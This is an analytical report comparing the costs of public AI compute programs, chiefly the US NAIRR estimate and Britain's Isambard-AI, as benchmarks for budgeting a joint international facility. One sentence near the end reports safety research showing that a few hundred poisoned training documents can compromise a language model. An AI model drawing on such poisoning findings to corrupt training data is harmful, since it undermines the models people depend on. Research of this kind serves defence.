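# Costs of national public AI compute programs as reference points for joint facilities

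## What public AI compute programs buy and how their size is measured

A public AI compute program is a government scheme to buy, build or rent computing equipment for people who develop or study artificial intelligence. Most users are university researchers, start-ups and public bodies that could not pay for such equipment themselves. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada and India have each given a cost figure for such a program.

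Those prices are relevant to anyone planning a joint facility, a computing facility that several governments or an international body pay for and use. A joint facility could give researchers shared access to computing, support safety research and the evaluation of AI models, or train frontier models, which are on par with the most capable in existence. Training frontier models requires a frontier cluster, which is one of the world's largest AI training sites at a given date.

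Anyone budgeting a joint facility has little cost data to start from, because companies own most of the world's AI computing and seldom publish what they paid for it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the cost of large commercial data centers from permits, satellite pictures of cooling equipment and an average price per watt. National programs supply some of the few public figures for computing that governments run or pay for.

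### The five programs

The American figure comes from *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), which estimates the six-year cost of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a network of computing, data and support for researchers. The NAIRR Task Force, a group of specialists from universities, government and private organizations, made the estimate.

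Britain's figure is the price of a single supercomputer, which the University of Bristol ordered from the manufacturer HPE with government money. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes the machine and its cost.

In Europe the purchase is co-funded. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body with 38 participating states according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), sets up "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with services for companies and researchers. EUbusiness reported that the EU would pay half the cost of the first seven. Of the five programs, EuroHPC is also the closest to a working joint facility.

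Canada has a program budget, a sum that a government sets aside before anyone has chosen the hardware. The *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, from the federal industry department (ISED), divides C$2 billion among commercial data centers, public supercomputers and a fund that helps firms buy computing time. Applications to build the main public machine closed only on June 1, 2026, according to ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*.

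Under the IndiaAI Mission, India rents AI chips from private companies, which bid an hourly price for each type. The lowest bid is called the L1 price, and other bidders must match it to take part, according to *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), a release from India's electronics and IT ministry (MeitY). The government then pays up to 40% of an eligible user's costs.

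### Why AI research needs special chips

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, often many billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers little by little while the model works through text, images or other data, and most of the work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices) by one another. An ordinary processor can do this, slowly. An accelerator is a processor specialized for AI computation, such as a GPU or Google's TPU, and it carries out thousands of the multiplications at once. When Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, have to decide whether an unfamiliar chip belongs in this class, they look among other things for circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, for memory fast enough to keep those circuits busy, and for support of short number formats. ("Chip" from here on means an accelerator.)

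The computing used for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and companies have bought most of the equipment. In Pilz and colleagues' sample, industry's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The sample covers only 10–20% of world capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain so large a change. The NAIRR Task Force had already reported that access to computing had become concentrated in large firms, rich universities and national laboratories, and that AI specialists were leaving academia for the few companies that had the machines.

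### What a cluster contains besides chips

A cluster is a group of chips that can work together on one job. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each an Nvidia H100 GPU packaged with a conventional processor. Each node (one computer within the cluster) holds four chips, and every chip has its own link of 200 gigabits per second to the network that joins the nodes. Chips must keep exchanging results during a training run, and a chip costs as much while it waits for data as while it works, so saving money on the network can leave expensive chips idle.

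About 20 petabytes of flash storage supplies the training data and holds checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model from which a run can restart after a fault. Each chip needs more than 500 watts, and liquid flowing through the cabinets cools the chips with less energy than air cooling would take. The equipment stands in a prefabricated data center on a car park at the edge of Bristol, alongside transformers, chillers and pumps. Staff keep the system running and help its users. Many AI researchers have only worked on commercial cloud services and are new to supercomputers.

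### Capital, operating and lifetime cost

Capital cost is what the owner pays once, for chips, network, storage, building and installation. Operating cost is what the owner pays each year for power, staff, maintenance and user support. Lifetime cost puts them together:

lifetime cost = capital cost + (operating cost per year × years in service)

Whether a program's reported cost includes running costs can change the figure enough to distort a comparison. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the cost of the Isambard-AI hardware and its data center at over £200 million, and the total with five to six years of running costs at over £300 million. Most of the difference is electricity, followed by the support team. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment account for about two thirds of the capital cost of a typical large AI data center, and the building, land and utility works account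 for the rest.

ISED's *Program guide*, which tells Canadian applicants how to present their costs, has a finer list that would serve a joint facility as a checklist:

- land, buildings and improvements to them
- computing, networking and data equipment
- power infrastructure
- cooling infrastructure
- software, data and digital assets
- physical and cyber security
- salaries and administration
- other costs, such as insurance and utilities.

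Even a list like this leaves unclear what a headline sum includes. Canada is offering the builder up to about C$890 million over seven fiscal years for design, construction and operation. User support and training belong to a separate "service layer," which has its own provider and is outside this call for applications. The Canadian sum therefore largely excludes user support, which the British sum includes, so the two are not directly comparable.

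The assumed years in service should be treated with the same suspicion, because spreading a machine's capital cost over six years instead of four lowers the yearly charge by a third. The NAIRR Task Force assumed six years. The Canadian guide lets applicants choose the number of years but requires a depreciation schedule, a table showing how fast each asset loses value and what it will still be worth in 2033.

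A renter pays an hourly price that isn't broken down into these categories. The price has to cover the owner's capital cost, operating cost and profit, and also the risk of idle chips if the owner bears that risk.

### Measures of size

The number of chips is the easiest measure to find but also the easiest to misread. India's tender listed the small Nvidia L4, at a lowest-bid (L1) price of 50 rupees an hour, alongside the much larger H200, at 140 rupees, and a total for the program counts each as one chip. Product names can also make counts ambiguous. Epoch AI points out that an Nvidia GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so a server with 36 superchips holds 72 GPUs, and either number may appear in a press release.

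Operations per second measure the chips' computing speed. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. A teraflop per second is 10¹² of these operations per second, a petaflop 10¹⁵ and an exaflop 10¹⁸. A speed figure means little without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Simulations of weather or nuclear reactions generally need 64 bits, because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI training works with much lower precision. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic, so the same chip can process many more of them per second.

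Peak speed doubles again with "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips calculations on numbers that the programmer has set to zero in a fixed pattern. Manufacturers often quote peak speeds with sparsity on, but as far as Epoch AI can tell, most frontier training runs don't use it. The speeds below come from NVIDIA's data sheet for the faster version of the H100, halved in rows that exclude sparsity. The last column is calculated from these speeds by division.

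| Number format | Peak speed of one H100 (teraflops per second) | H100s needed for one exaflop per second |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, general circuits | 34 | 29,400 |
| 64-bit, matrix circuits | 67 | 14,900 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 989 | 1,010 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | 505 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 253 |

Isambard-AI therefore has two official speeds, 21 exaflops at 8 bits and about 250 petaflops at 64 bits, which differ by a factor of more than eighty. Some announcements omit the precision. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the Indian government has ordered a machine of "around 1.1 EFLOPS" for a state data center in Delhi. Matching that would take about 280 H100s if it is an 8-bit figure with sparsity, or around 16,400 if it is a 64-bit figure.

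H100-equivalents get round much of this. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and the unit makes it possible to add up chips of different types and generations. Epoch AI calculates it from peak speed at 8 bits without sparsity:

H100-equivalents = peak operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A conversion to H100-equivalents must use the same convention for the machine's speed and the speed of a single H100. Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops include sparsity, but the H100 figure of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second does not. Dividing the first by the second gives about 10,600 H100-equivalents for a machine that holds 5,448 H100s. Halving the 21 exaflops first gives about 5,300, which is close to the actual count.

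H100-equivalents still measure peak speed. Utilization, the share of that peak a training run achieves, depends on the network, the software and the job. H100-equivalents also don't show whether the chips can work together. Pilz and colleagues count a system as one AI supercomputer only if it stands on a single connected campus. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that fourteen companies supply India's chips. The total across all of them is not the size of a machine on which anyone could train one large model.

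IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, without cooling and other losses. It is often the firmest limit on a site, since a grid connection takes longer to enlarge than an order for chips. When the type and number of chips are known, Epoch AI estimates it like this:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the factor of 1.14 allows for the remaining IT equipment. The whole site draws more. The ratio of total power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, and Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. A 5-megawatt connection, the size that limited Isambard-AI, would leave 4.2 megawatts for computing at a PUE of 1.2 and 3.6 megawatts at 1.4. Isambard-AI's designers aim for an operating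 PUE below 1.1, helped by liquid cooling and Bristol's mild weather. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a gigawatt can power about a million American homes, so 5 megawatts can power about 5,000.

A chip-hour is one accelerator available for one hour, so a single chip provides 8,760 chip-hours a year and Isambard-AI provides about 48 million. ANI reported that the Indian government had approved about 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by August 2026. Isambard-AI could supply that many in about ten weeks.

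Available hours are not the same as hours that anyone uses. Occupancy is the share of available chip-hours that users take up, and it feeds directly into what a used hour costs:

cost per used chip-hour = lifetime cost ÷ (number of chips × 8,760 × years in service × occupancy)

At half occupancy, each used hour costs nearly twice as much as at full occupancy, because power is the only large expense that falls when chips are idle. An Indian official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". In the latest bidding round, the government will buy five years of chip time from the winning companies and allocate it as applicants come forward, so the state will pay for idle chips instead of the companies.

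## Estimating a budget from expected users: the US National AI Research Resource

The US NAIRR Task Force based its $2.6 billion estimate on expected users rather than on a specific machine. It calculated what the government had been paying per user of scientific computing, allowed for a growing number of AI researchers, and added the cost of running the whole resource. Its January 2023 report includes enough detail for an outsider to reproduce most of the calculation.

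### From past users to a total

As a stand-in for future demand, the Task Force took one federal agency's spending on advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. Applicants had asked for more computer time than the agency could offer, an oversubscription of "about 125 percent". After allowing for this, the Task Force concluded that the agency would have had to invest over $1 billion in those six years. The money would have served about 19,000 users, who worked on some 2,300 projects with about $6 billion of federal research funding. That gives two ratios:

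- about $53 million of computing per 1,000 users
- about $169 million of computing per $1 billion of research funding.

One user therefore cost about $53,000 over six years, or just under $9,000 a year.

The allowance for unmet demand is ambiguous. If requests came to 125% of the available time, the agency spent about $800 million. If they exceeded the available time by 125%, it spent about $450 million, and the allowance makes up more than half of the $1 billion.

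The agency may well be the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the shared computing at American universities. NSF says its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure supports over 20,000 researchers and students and made awards of about $245 million in fiscal year 2024. That is around $12,000 per person per year, including networks, software and training, so the Task Force's $9,000 for computing alone is at least the right order of magnitude.

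To estimate future users from past ones, the Task Force assumed that all federally funded AI researchers in the intended communities would use the NAIRR to some extent, and that their average use would match that of a typical user of advanced computing. It then allowed for rapid growth in the field and settled on $2.25 billion for computing and other resources. It gives no growth rate, so this step can't be checked. At $53 million per 1,000 users, $2.25 billion implies about 42,000 users.

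The number of people to count is very uncertain. Analysts working for the Task Force found 404,858 researchers at US institutions who had published at least one AI-related paper between 2016 and 2021, but only 14,619 who had published five or more. At $53,000 per user, the larger group would cost over $21 billion and the smaller one about $775 million. Elsewhere in the report, the Task Force aims to serve 150,000 researchers, including students. They would cost about $8 billion at the same rate, so the plan must depend on either much cheaper computing or much lighter use than in the past.

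### What the $2.6 billion covers

The Task Force divided the budget into three parts. All amounts are in 2022 dollars, with no allowance for inflation or for falling chip prices.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $375 million | $2,250 million |
| Operating entity | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
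| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2,650 million |

Resource providers are the universities, laboratories and companies that would run the computers or supply data and training. The operating entity is a separate organization that would combine these resources into one service. Its budget of $60 million a year would include $15 million for training and user support, $15 million for its own research and development, $10 million for a central portal and the integration of resources, $5 million for data, and $15 million for other items such as advisory boards. The Task Force based the total on experience that running complex research infrastructure costs about 20% a year of what the resources themselves cost. The $60 million is a little lower, at 16% of the yearly sum for resource providers.

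New providers would join every two years, in rounds of $750 million, and each would serve for six years. The six-year budget therefore pays for three rounds. If each round started work as soon as it was funded, the first would serve for six years within the budget period, the second for four and the third for two, so 12 of the 18 years of service paid for would fall within the period and six would come later. If a joint facility also staggered its purchases, its first six years of spending would likewise not equal the cost of six years at full capacity.

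The Task Force also contradicts itself about when the resource would reach full capacity. It expects this "near the end of year 2", but the first round was to supply only about a third of the final capacity, with further rounds every other year. On that schedule, the last third would be funded in about the fifth year.

### The 20 percent rule

Only part of the $2.25 billion would buy equipment. The Task Force advised that a resource's yearly operating cost should be no more than 20% of its purchase price. Over six years of service, the share of an award left for the purchase is then:

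purchase share = 1 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.2) ≈ 45%

The other 55% goes to operation. Of the largest award the Task Force would allow, $200 million, about $90 million would buy the machine and $110 million would run it. Applied to all resource providers, the rule leaves about $1.02 billion for equipment, or less than 40% of the headline figure. This overestimates spending on computing hardware, because some providers would supply data or training instead.

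Since 20% is a ceiling, 45% is the least that a compliant six-year award would leave for the purchase. The result depends heavily on the real operating cost:

| Yearly operating cost as a share of purchase price | Purchase share over six years | Equipment within $2.25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | $1.41 billion |
| 15% | 53% | $1.18 billion |
| 20% | 45% | $1.02 billion |
| 25% | 40% | $0.90 billion |

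Isambard-AI is near the top of this table. Its capital cost is a little over £200 million, and running it for five to six years adds about £100 million, or 8–10% of the capital cost per year. The 20% rule would give a machine like Isambard-AI an operating budget about twice as large as the British expect to spend, partly because the British capital cost includes a data center, and a building needs less upkeep for its price than computers do.

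### Could a billion dollars buy the planned capacity?

At full capacity, the Task Force wanted the NAIRR to supply 140–180 million hours a year on nodes with four GPUs each. That works out at:

140 million ÷ 8,760 × 4 ≈ 64,000 GPUs

180 million ÷ 8,760 × 4 ≈ 82,000 GPUs

These GPUs would have to run without pause. At 80% occupancy the NAIRR would need 80,000 to 103,000 of them.

A budget of $1.02 billion for 64,000–82,000 GPUs comes to between $12,500 and $16,000 per GPU, which has to cover the GPU and its share of the server, network and storage. Isambard-AI cost about £37,000 per chip, or $46,000 at $1.25 to the pound. The building may account for about a third of that, if Epoch AI's estimate for large commercial data centers holds here, which would leave around $31,000 per chip. At these prices, $1.02 billion would buy about 22,000 chips with the building included, or about 33,000 without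 it. The budget was therefore too small for the planned number of GPUs, at least if they were to be comparable to the H100.

Renting would widen the gap. The Task Force planned to use both public machines and commercial cloud services but did not settle the proportions. In *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says the institute's research found that federal machines in continuous use cost one-seventh as much as subsidized cloud credits. If a quarter of the providers' money went to cloud services at seven times the price, the NAIRR would lose about a fifth of its capacity.

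Yet the Task Force did not have H100s in mind, and its other yardstick reveals roughly what it did have in mind. It calculated that full capacity could give 75,000 users 1,000 node-hours each and also let up to 120 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. The users would take up 75 million node-hours, which leaves this much for each team:

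(140 to 180 million − 75 million) ÷ 120 ≈ 540,000 to 875,000 node-hours

With four GPUs per node, that is 2.2–3.5 million chip-hours. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so the Task Force must have assumed that each GPU would run at about 25–40 teraflops in practice. That is the speed one would expect from Nvidia's V100, released in 2017.

An H100 at 40% utilization runs at about 400 teraflops and could train GPT-3 in about 220,000 chip-hours, a tenth to a sixteenth of the Task Force's allowance. The 64,000–82,000 planned GPUs would therefore have the computing capacity of about 5,000–6,500 H100s, roughly the size of Isambard-AI. At the British price, those H100s would cost $240–300 million. A billion dollars could have bought more than three times the planned computing capacity, though not the planned number of GPUs if they were H100s.

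The cost of a target in node-hours depends on the chip, so anyone who reuses the capacity goal should convert it into operations before pricing it. The plan's implied cost per hour is risky to reuse for the same reason. Dividing $375 million a year by the planned chip-hours gives 52 to 67 cents per hour, which looks very cheap for an H100 but is expensive for the amount of work a V100 does.

### How the GPT-3 yardstick has aged

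The Task Force called GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), one of the largest and most expensive deep-learning models to date. That was already doubtful in January 2023. The Task Force itself mentioned two far larger models from 2021 in the same report, one from Google with 1.6 trillion parameters and one from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with 1.75 trillion. Its cost examples came from a 2020 paper and only went up to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which cost about $1.6 million to train.

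With today's faster chips, all 120 GPT-3-sized projects together would need about 26 million H100-hours, which Isambard-AI could supply in under seven months. But the largest training runs have grown faster than chips have improved. If their compute has grown even fourfold a year since 2020, the lower end of the four- to fivefold range, the largest runs of 2026 use about 4,000 times as much compute as GPT-3's did. The NAIRR's 120 yearly projects would then add up to only about 3% of one such run.

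Plenty of research on how models learn, or why they fail, works well at the scale of GPT-3. But a GPT-3-sized project is no longer a good measure of access to the leading edge of the field, as it was meant to be in 2023.

### What the government has funded

In the United States, an authorizing act sets up a program and an appropriation funds it. The Task Force asked Congress for both and drafted an authorizing law. Members of Congress introduced a similar bill, the CREATE AI Act, in 2023 and again in 2025. Meanwhile, NSF began a pilot in January 2024 that used existing public machines and contributions from companies.

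By early 2026 the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Companies have contributed much of their share in kind, as cloud access, software or technical help. Nvidia contributed access to at least four of its DGX server nodes for at least a month, plus technical support, according to *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, AInauten's summary of a company post. With the usual eight chips per node, that minimum is about 23,000 chip-hours, or a tenth of what training GPT-3 would take on H100s.

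The pilot is a poor source of prices because it includes contributions in kind. The list price of donated cloud time overstates what it costs the donor, particularly if the chips would otherwise have been idle. Donors can also withdraw their offers. Unlike for the pilot, the company share is on record for a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open AI models for science. NSF contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, so public money makes up less than half of that total.

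In September 2026, NSF took a step toward a permanent NAIRR, whose full name is now the "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing", according to *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026). UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* reports an award of $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The new center will build the national portal, coordinate the resource providers, and offer support and training. Its award averages $7 million a year, whereas the Task Force had budgeted $25 million a year for roughly the same work (the portal, integration, training and user support).

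The Task Force's figure was not necessarily inflated. The San Diego and Texas centers already pay for portals and support staff with other NSF money, and the Texas center can reuse software it has developed over two decades. A joint facility that had to hire its staff and write its software from scratch would be closer to the situation the Task Force was budgeting for.

NSF has paid for other parts of the resource separately. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency will initially support 10 state and regional hubs, and NSF has announced $83 million for data infrastructure. Together with the operations center, these programs total $218 million, about half of what the Task Force wanted for a single year. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the public machines on which the pilot runs.

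The $440 million a year that the Task Force originally requested would have been almost 1.8 times what NSF's cyberinfrastructure office spent on all its programs in fiscal year 2025, although the Task Force wanted several agencies to share the cost. According to NSF (2026), the office spent $249 million that year, not counting construction of the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large national computing project led by the Texas center. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $655 million for AI of every kind, from basic research to education, and $81 million for the computing facility.

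However, budget requests are a weak guide to what an agency will get. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* lists a request of $3.9 billion for all of NSF in fiscal year 2026, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion. For 2027, the administration has again asked for about $4 billion. A program that depends on new equipment every two years is very vulnerable to swings of this size. If one round isn't funded, the program will lack a third of its planned capacity for the next six years.

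The Energy Department instead builds AI machines at its national laboratories jointly with chip companies, which invest alongside the government. In October 2025 it announced two systems at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle: Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. R&D World lists $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, another national laboratory, in the administration's 2027 budget request. That one item is larger than the Task Force's whole equipment budget for six years. Dividing it by the number of chips would not give a price per chip, because the result would leave out whatever the companies pay and whatever they receive in return.

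### Does past use understate demand?

A limitation of the Task Force's method is that past use shows only what people did with the computing they could get. The 19,000 users don't include students at small colleges who never applied for time, or specialists who had already left for companies with better machines. Researchers who knew they couldn't get enough time to train a large model probably asked for smaller projects. The correction for oversubscription can't recover that demand because it covers only requests that people made.

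Some later evidence points the same way. The National Academies' 2026 study *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* finds that the number of researchers who rely on such infrastructure and the cost of the hardware are both rising rapidly, and faster than public investment. Requests to the pilot are harder to interpret, because applicants fit their requests to what a program is likely to grant. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, for example, received 5,000 hours on a Texas system, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that took part in the pilot, cites requests for 100 million GPU-hours, which would have fitted easily within the Task Force's goal of 190–240 million chip-hours a year for the NAIRR's first stage of operation. OpenMined thinks the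 bottleneck in many fields is access to private data, which more chips would not relieve.

Soon after the estimate came out, Stanford HAI asked Wald whether $2.6 billion was reasonable. He said it was hard to tell without knowing the government's scoring methods and running different scenarios, such as different numbers of researchers taking up the offer. The Task Force published a single total, but a range for low and high uptake would have been more useful.

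The reply to the objection is that the NAIRR was meant to broaden access, so the number of people served mattered more than the size of the largest project any of them could run. When NSF released the report, its director spoke of "on-ramps for participation" for many kinds of researchers and communities. The Task Force's spending rules fit this aim. It wanted at least 18 resource providers in the long run and at least six awards in each $750 million round, which makes the average award $125 million at most. For such a program, it is sensible to set the budget by multiplying average use by the number of users, because heavy and light users balance out.

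I find the reply convincing for ordinary research computing and not for large training projects.

 

A project that needs 10,000 chips for three months uses about 22 million chip-hours, as much as 5,500 users with 1,000 node-hours each, and it needs all the chips at once and in one place. An average over past users can't reveal this need. The Task Force wanted at least one machine able to train models with a trillion parameters, but its cap on awards makes this difficult. A provider with $90 million for the purchase could buy about 2,000 chips at Isambard-AI's price. With the cap unchanged, a larger total budget would only have produced more machines of that size.

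## Pricing a machine bought outright: Isambard-AI and the UK AI Research Resource

The power supply at its site determined the size of Isambard-AI. In March 2023, an independent review recommended that Britain set up an AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national pool of computing for AI research, with at least 3,000 AI chips. In July, officials asked supercomputing centers which could house a large machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol had a site with up to 5 megawatts of power and proposed a machine of 3,000 chips. The government then asked for the largest system that power supply could run, and HPE and Nvidia fit 5,448 chips within that limit, according to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues.

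The government announced the project on September 13, 2023, and the university invited bids the same day. Suppliers had two weeks to respond, and only HPE did. Isambard-AI's price is firmer than the American estimate because it comes from a contract for a machine that now exists, but there was no other bid to compare it with.

### What £225 million bought

The government awarded the university £225 million, according to HPE's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023). Divided by the number of chips, that gives:

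£225 million ÷ 5,448 ≈ £41,300 per chip

This is about $52,000 per chip at $1.25 to the pound. The £37,000 per chip used for the NAIRR comparison was a minimum, because it was based on the designers' figure of "over £200 million". At the higher price, the NAIRR's $1.02 billion for equipment would buy about 20,000 such chips instead of 22,000.

The chips are Nvidia GH200s. Twelve large cabinets hold 440 chips each, and a thirteenth holds the 168 chips of the first phase. The main storage system can write up to 1,980 gigabytes per second, so saving a 10-terabyte checkpoint takes about five seconds and uses little computing time. A smaller storage system of about 3.5 petabytes lets groups of users keep sensitive data separate.

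The site measures 550 square meters. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* describes the machine's housing as looking like four large shipping containers joined together, with no offices or toilets. The university puts the PUE at about 1.06, so at most 4.7 of the 5 megawatts reach the computing equipment. That is about 870 watts per chip, including the chip's share of storage and networking.

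The machine's speed at each precision is shown below. The measured speed and the higher of the two 64-bit peaks are from TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* (2025), which reproduces them from the June 2025 TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers by 64-bit performance.

| Number format | Speed of the whole machine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 21 exaflops per second | designers' figure |
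| 8-bit, without sparsity | 10.8 exaflops per second | 5,448 × peak of one H100 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 5.4 exaflops per second | 5,448 × peak of one H100 |
| 64-bit, peak | 250–279 petaflops per second | designers' figure; TOP500 |
| 64-bit, measured | 217 petaflops per second | TOP500 |

The contract with HPE was worth £175.9 million before value-added tax (VAT), according to the University of Bristol's contract notice of November 2023. It covers the computers, network, storage, data center units and software, as well as five years of support, training and eventual decommissioning. With VAT at the standard 20%, the price comes to £211 million. That is consistent with the designers' figure of "over £200 million" and leaves £14 million of the award, some of which probably paid for preparing the site. A joint facility could pay much less tax, since international organizations are often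 exempt. Without VAT, the contract price is about £32,300 per chip.

A GH200 is worth about £25,000, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. At that price, Isambard-AI's 5,448 GH200s come to £136 million, or 77% of the contract before tax, which leaves about £40 million for everything else. The valuation is rough, but it suggests that the data center took up much less than a third of the capital cost, the share Epoch AI finds typical for buildings, land and utilities. Bristol already had a site with power. A joint facility on a new site would also have to pay for land, a building and a grid connection.

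### From announcement to launch

The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* called for a first phase of 168 chips by March 31, 2024, and the full machine by September 30. The hardware for the first phase was on time. The data center arrived in pieces on trucks on March 11, and the team switched on the computer on March 26. Pilot users got access later that year.

The full machine took longer. In April 2024 its designers still expected it to be in production by the end of the year, but HPE did not install the remaining 5,280 chips until early 2025. The science secretary, Peter Kyle, launched the machine in July 2025, about ten months after the date in the grant terms, and regular users started in August. The university says the build took less than 18 months, while a traditional supercomputer of this size takes three to five years from funding to deployment.

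The delay may also raise the yearly cost. The grant is meant to cover five years of operation after the machine passes its acceptance tests, but the initial grant period ends in December 2029, less than four and a half years after regular use began. The terms allow a one-year extension, enough to complete the five years. If the grant were not extended and the machine closed when it ended, the capital cost would be about £51 million per year of service instead of £45 million.

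### One machine or two for £300 million?

Sources disagree about what the government's £300 million covers. TechFinitive reports that Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build and will cost roughly £75 million to run over five years, a total of about £300 million for that machine alone. However, UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* (2023), an announcement from the national research funding agency, describes a £300 million package for the whole AIRR, including a second machine, Dawn, at the University of Cambridge. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) also includes both machines in the £300 million.

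The two £300 million figures are separate sums. The designers' total of over £300 million is for Isambard-AI alone and includes running costs of something like £75–100 million. The package is about the same size but is for both Isambard-AI and Dawn. It can't cover Dawn and all of Isambard-AI's running costs as well, so part of the money must come from elsewhere.

A rough calculation supports the £75 million, or £15 million a year. The Bristol center has about 35 staff, who would cost £2.8 million a year, assuming £80,000 each. The remaining £12.2 million would pay for 5 megawatts around the clock at 28 pence per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price for a British business that, like the university, pays extra for renewable electricity.

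The grant terms list utilities, security and staff among the costs covered, so a third interpretation is that the £225 million was the whole grant and included five years of operation. But that would leave only £14 million after the HPE contract and VAT. This is less than £3 million a year, which would pay the staff and leave nothing for electricity.

The choice changes the lifetime cost per chip considerably:

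| Interpretation | Total | Lifetime cost per chip | Per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £225 million covers five years of operation | £225 million | £41,300 | £8,300 |
| £225 million plus £75 million over five years | £300 million | £55,100 | £11,000 |
| The same yearly running cost for six years | £315 million | £57,800 | £9,600 |
| £300 million mistaken for the capital cost, plus £75 million | £375 million | £68,800 | £13,800 |

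The best estimate is £55,100 per chip over five years. It implies an annual operating cost of 6.7% of capital cost, below the 8–10% derived earlier from the designers' rounder figures and a third of the NAIRR Task Force's 20% ceiling. Part of the difference comes from accounting, because the HPE contract includes five years of support that another program might count as an operating cost.

### Who uses the machine

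Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects with more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The machine costs £60 million a year, including a fifth of its capital cost, or about £15,000 (nearly $19,000) per user. The NAIRR Task Force's figure was just under $9,000 per user. The British users may be getting more computing for the money. If the chips were never idle, the average user would have had about 12,000 chip-hours.

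The university also reports that every call for access has been oversubscribed, but applications don't show how busy the chips are. During the first phase, almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours between January and early June 2025, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. The 168 chips could have supplied about 620,000 hours in that time, so occupancy was about 16%, though pilot projects on an unfinished service are a poor guide to how busy the full machine will be.

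Access is free for British researchers, public bodies, and small and medium-sized companies. One call offered 2 million GPU-hours across Isambard-AI and Dawn, in awards of 50,000 to 150,000 hours over six months, according to UKRI. Another, described in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, offers larger awards of 200,000 to 1 million hours for AI in science. A million hours over six months equals about 230 chips running continuously, or 4% of Isambard-AI. These calls therefore divide the machine among many medium-sized projects, much as the NAIRR was meant to do, rather than giving one team most of it for a large training run.

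The government has reserved some access for its own priorities. In 2023 it promised priority access to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which studied the risks of advanced models and later became the AI Security Institute. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), guarantees dedicated access for the institute and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. Companies that receive money from the £500 million Sovereign AI fund also get dedicated time.

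One of the institute's projects on the machine, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. The researchers found that a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model. Isambard-AI is a useful precedent for a joint facility meant to support safety research because it shows that safety researchers can share a machine with universities and start-ups. However, every hour guaranteed to safety researchers is unavailable for the open calls.

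### Dawn, Zenith and the twentyfold expansion

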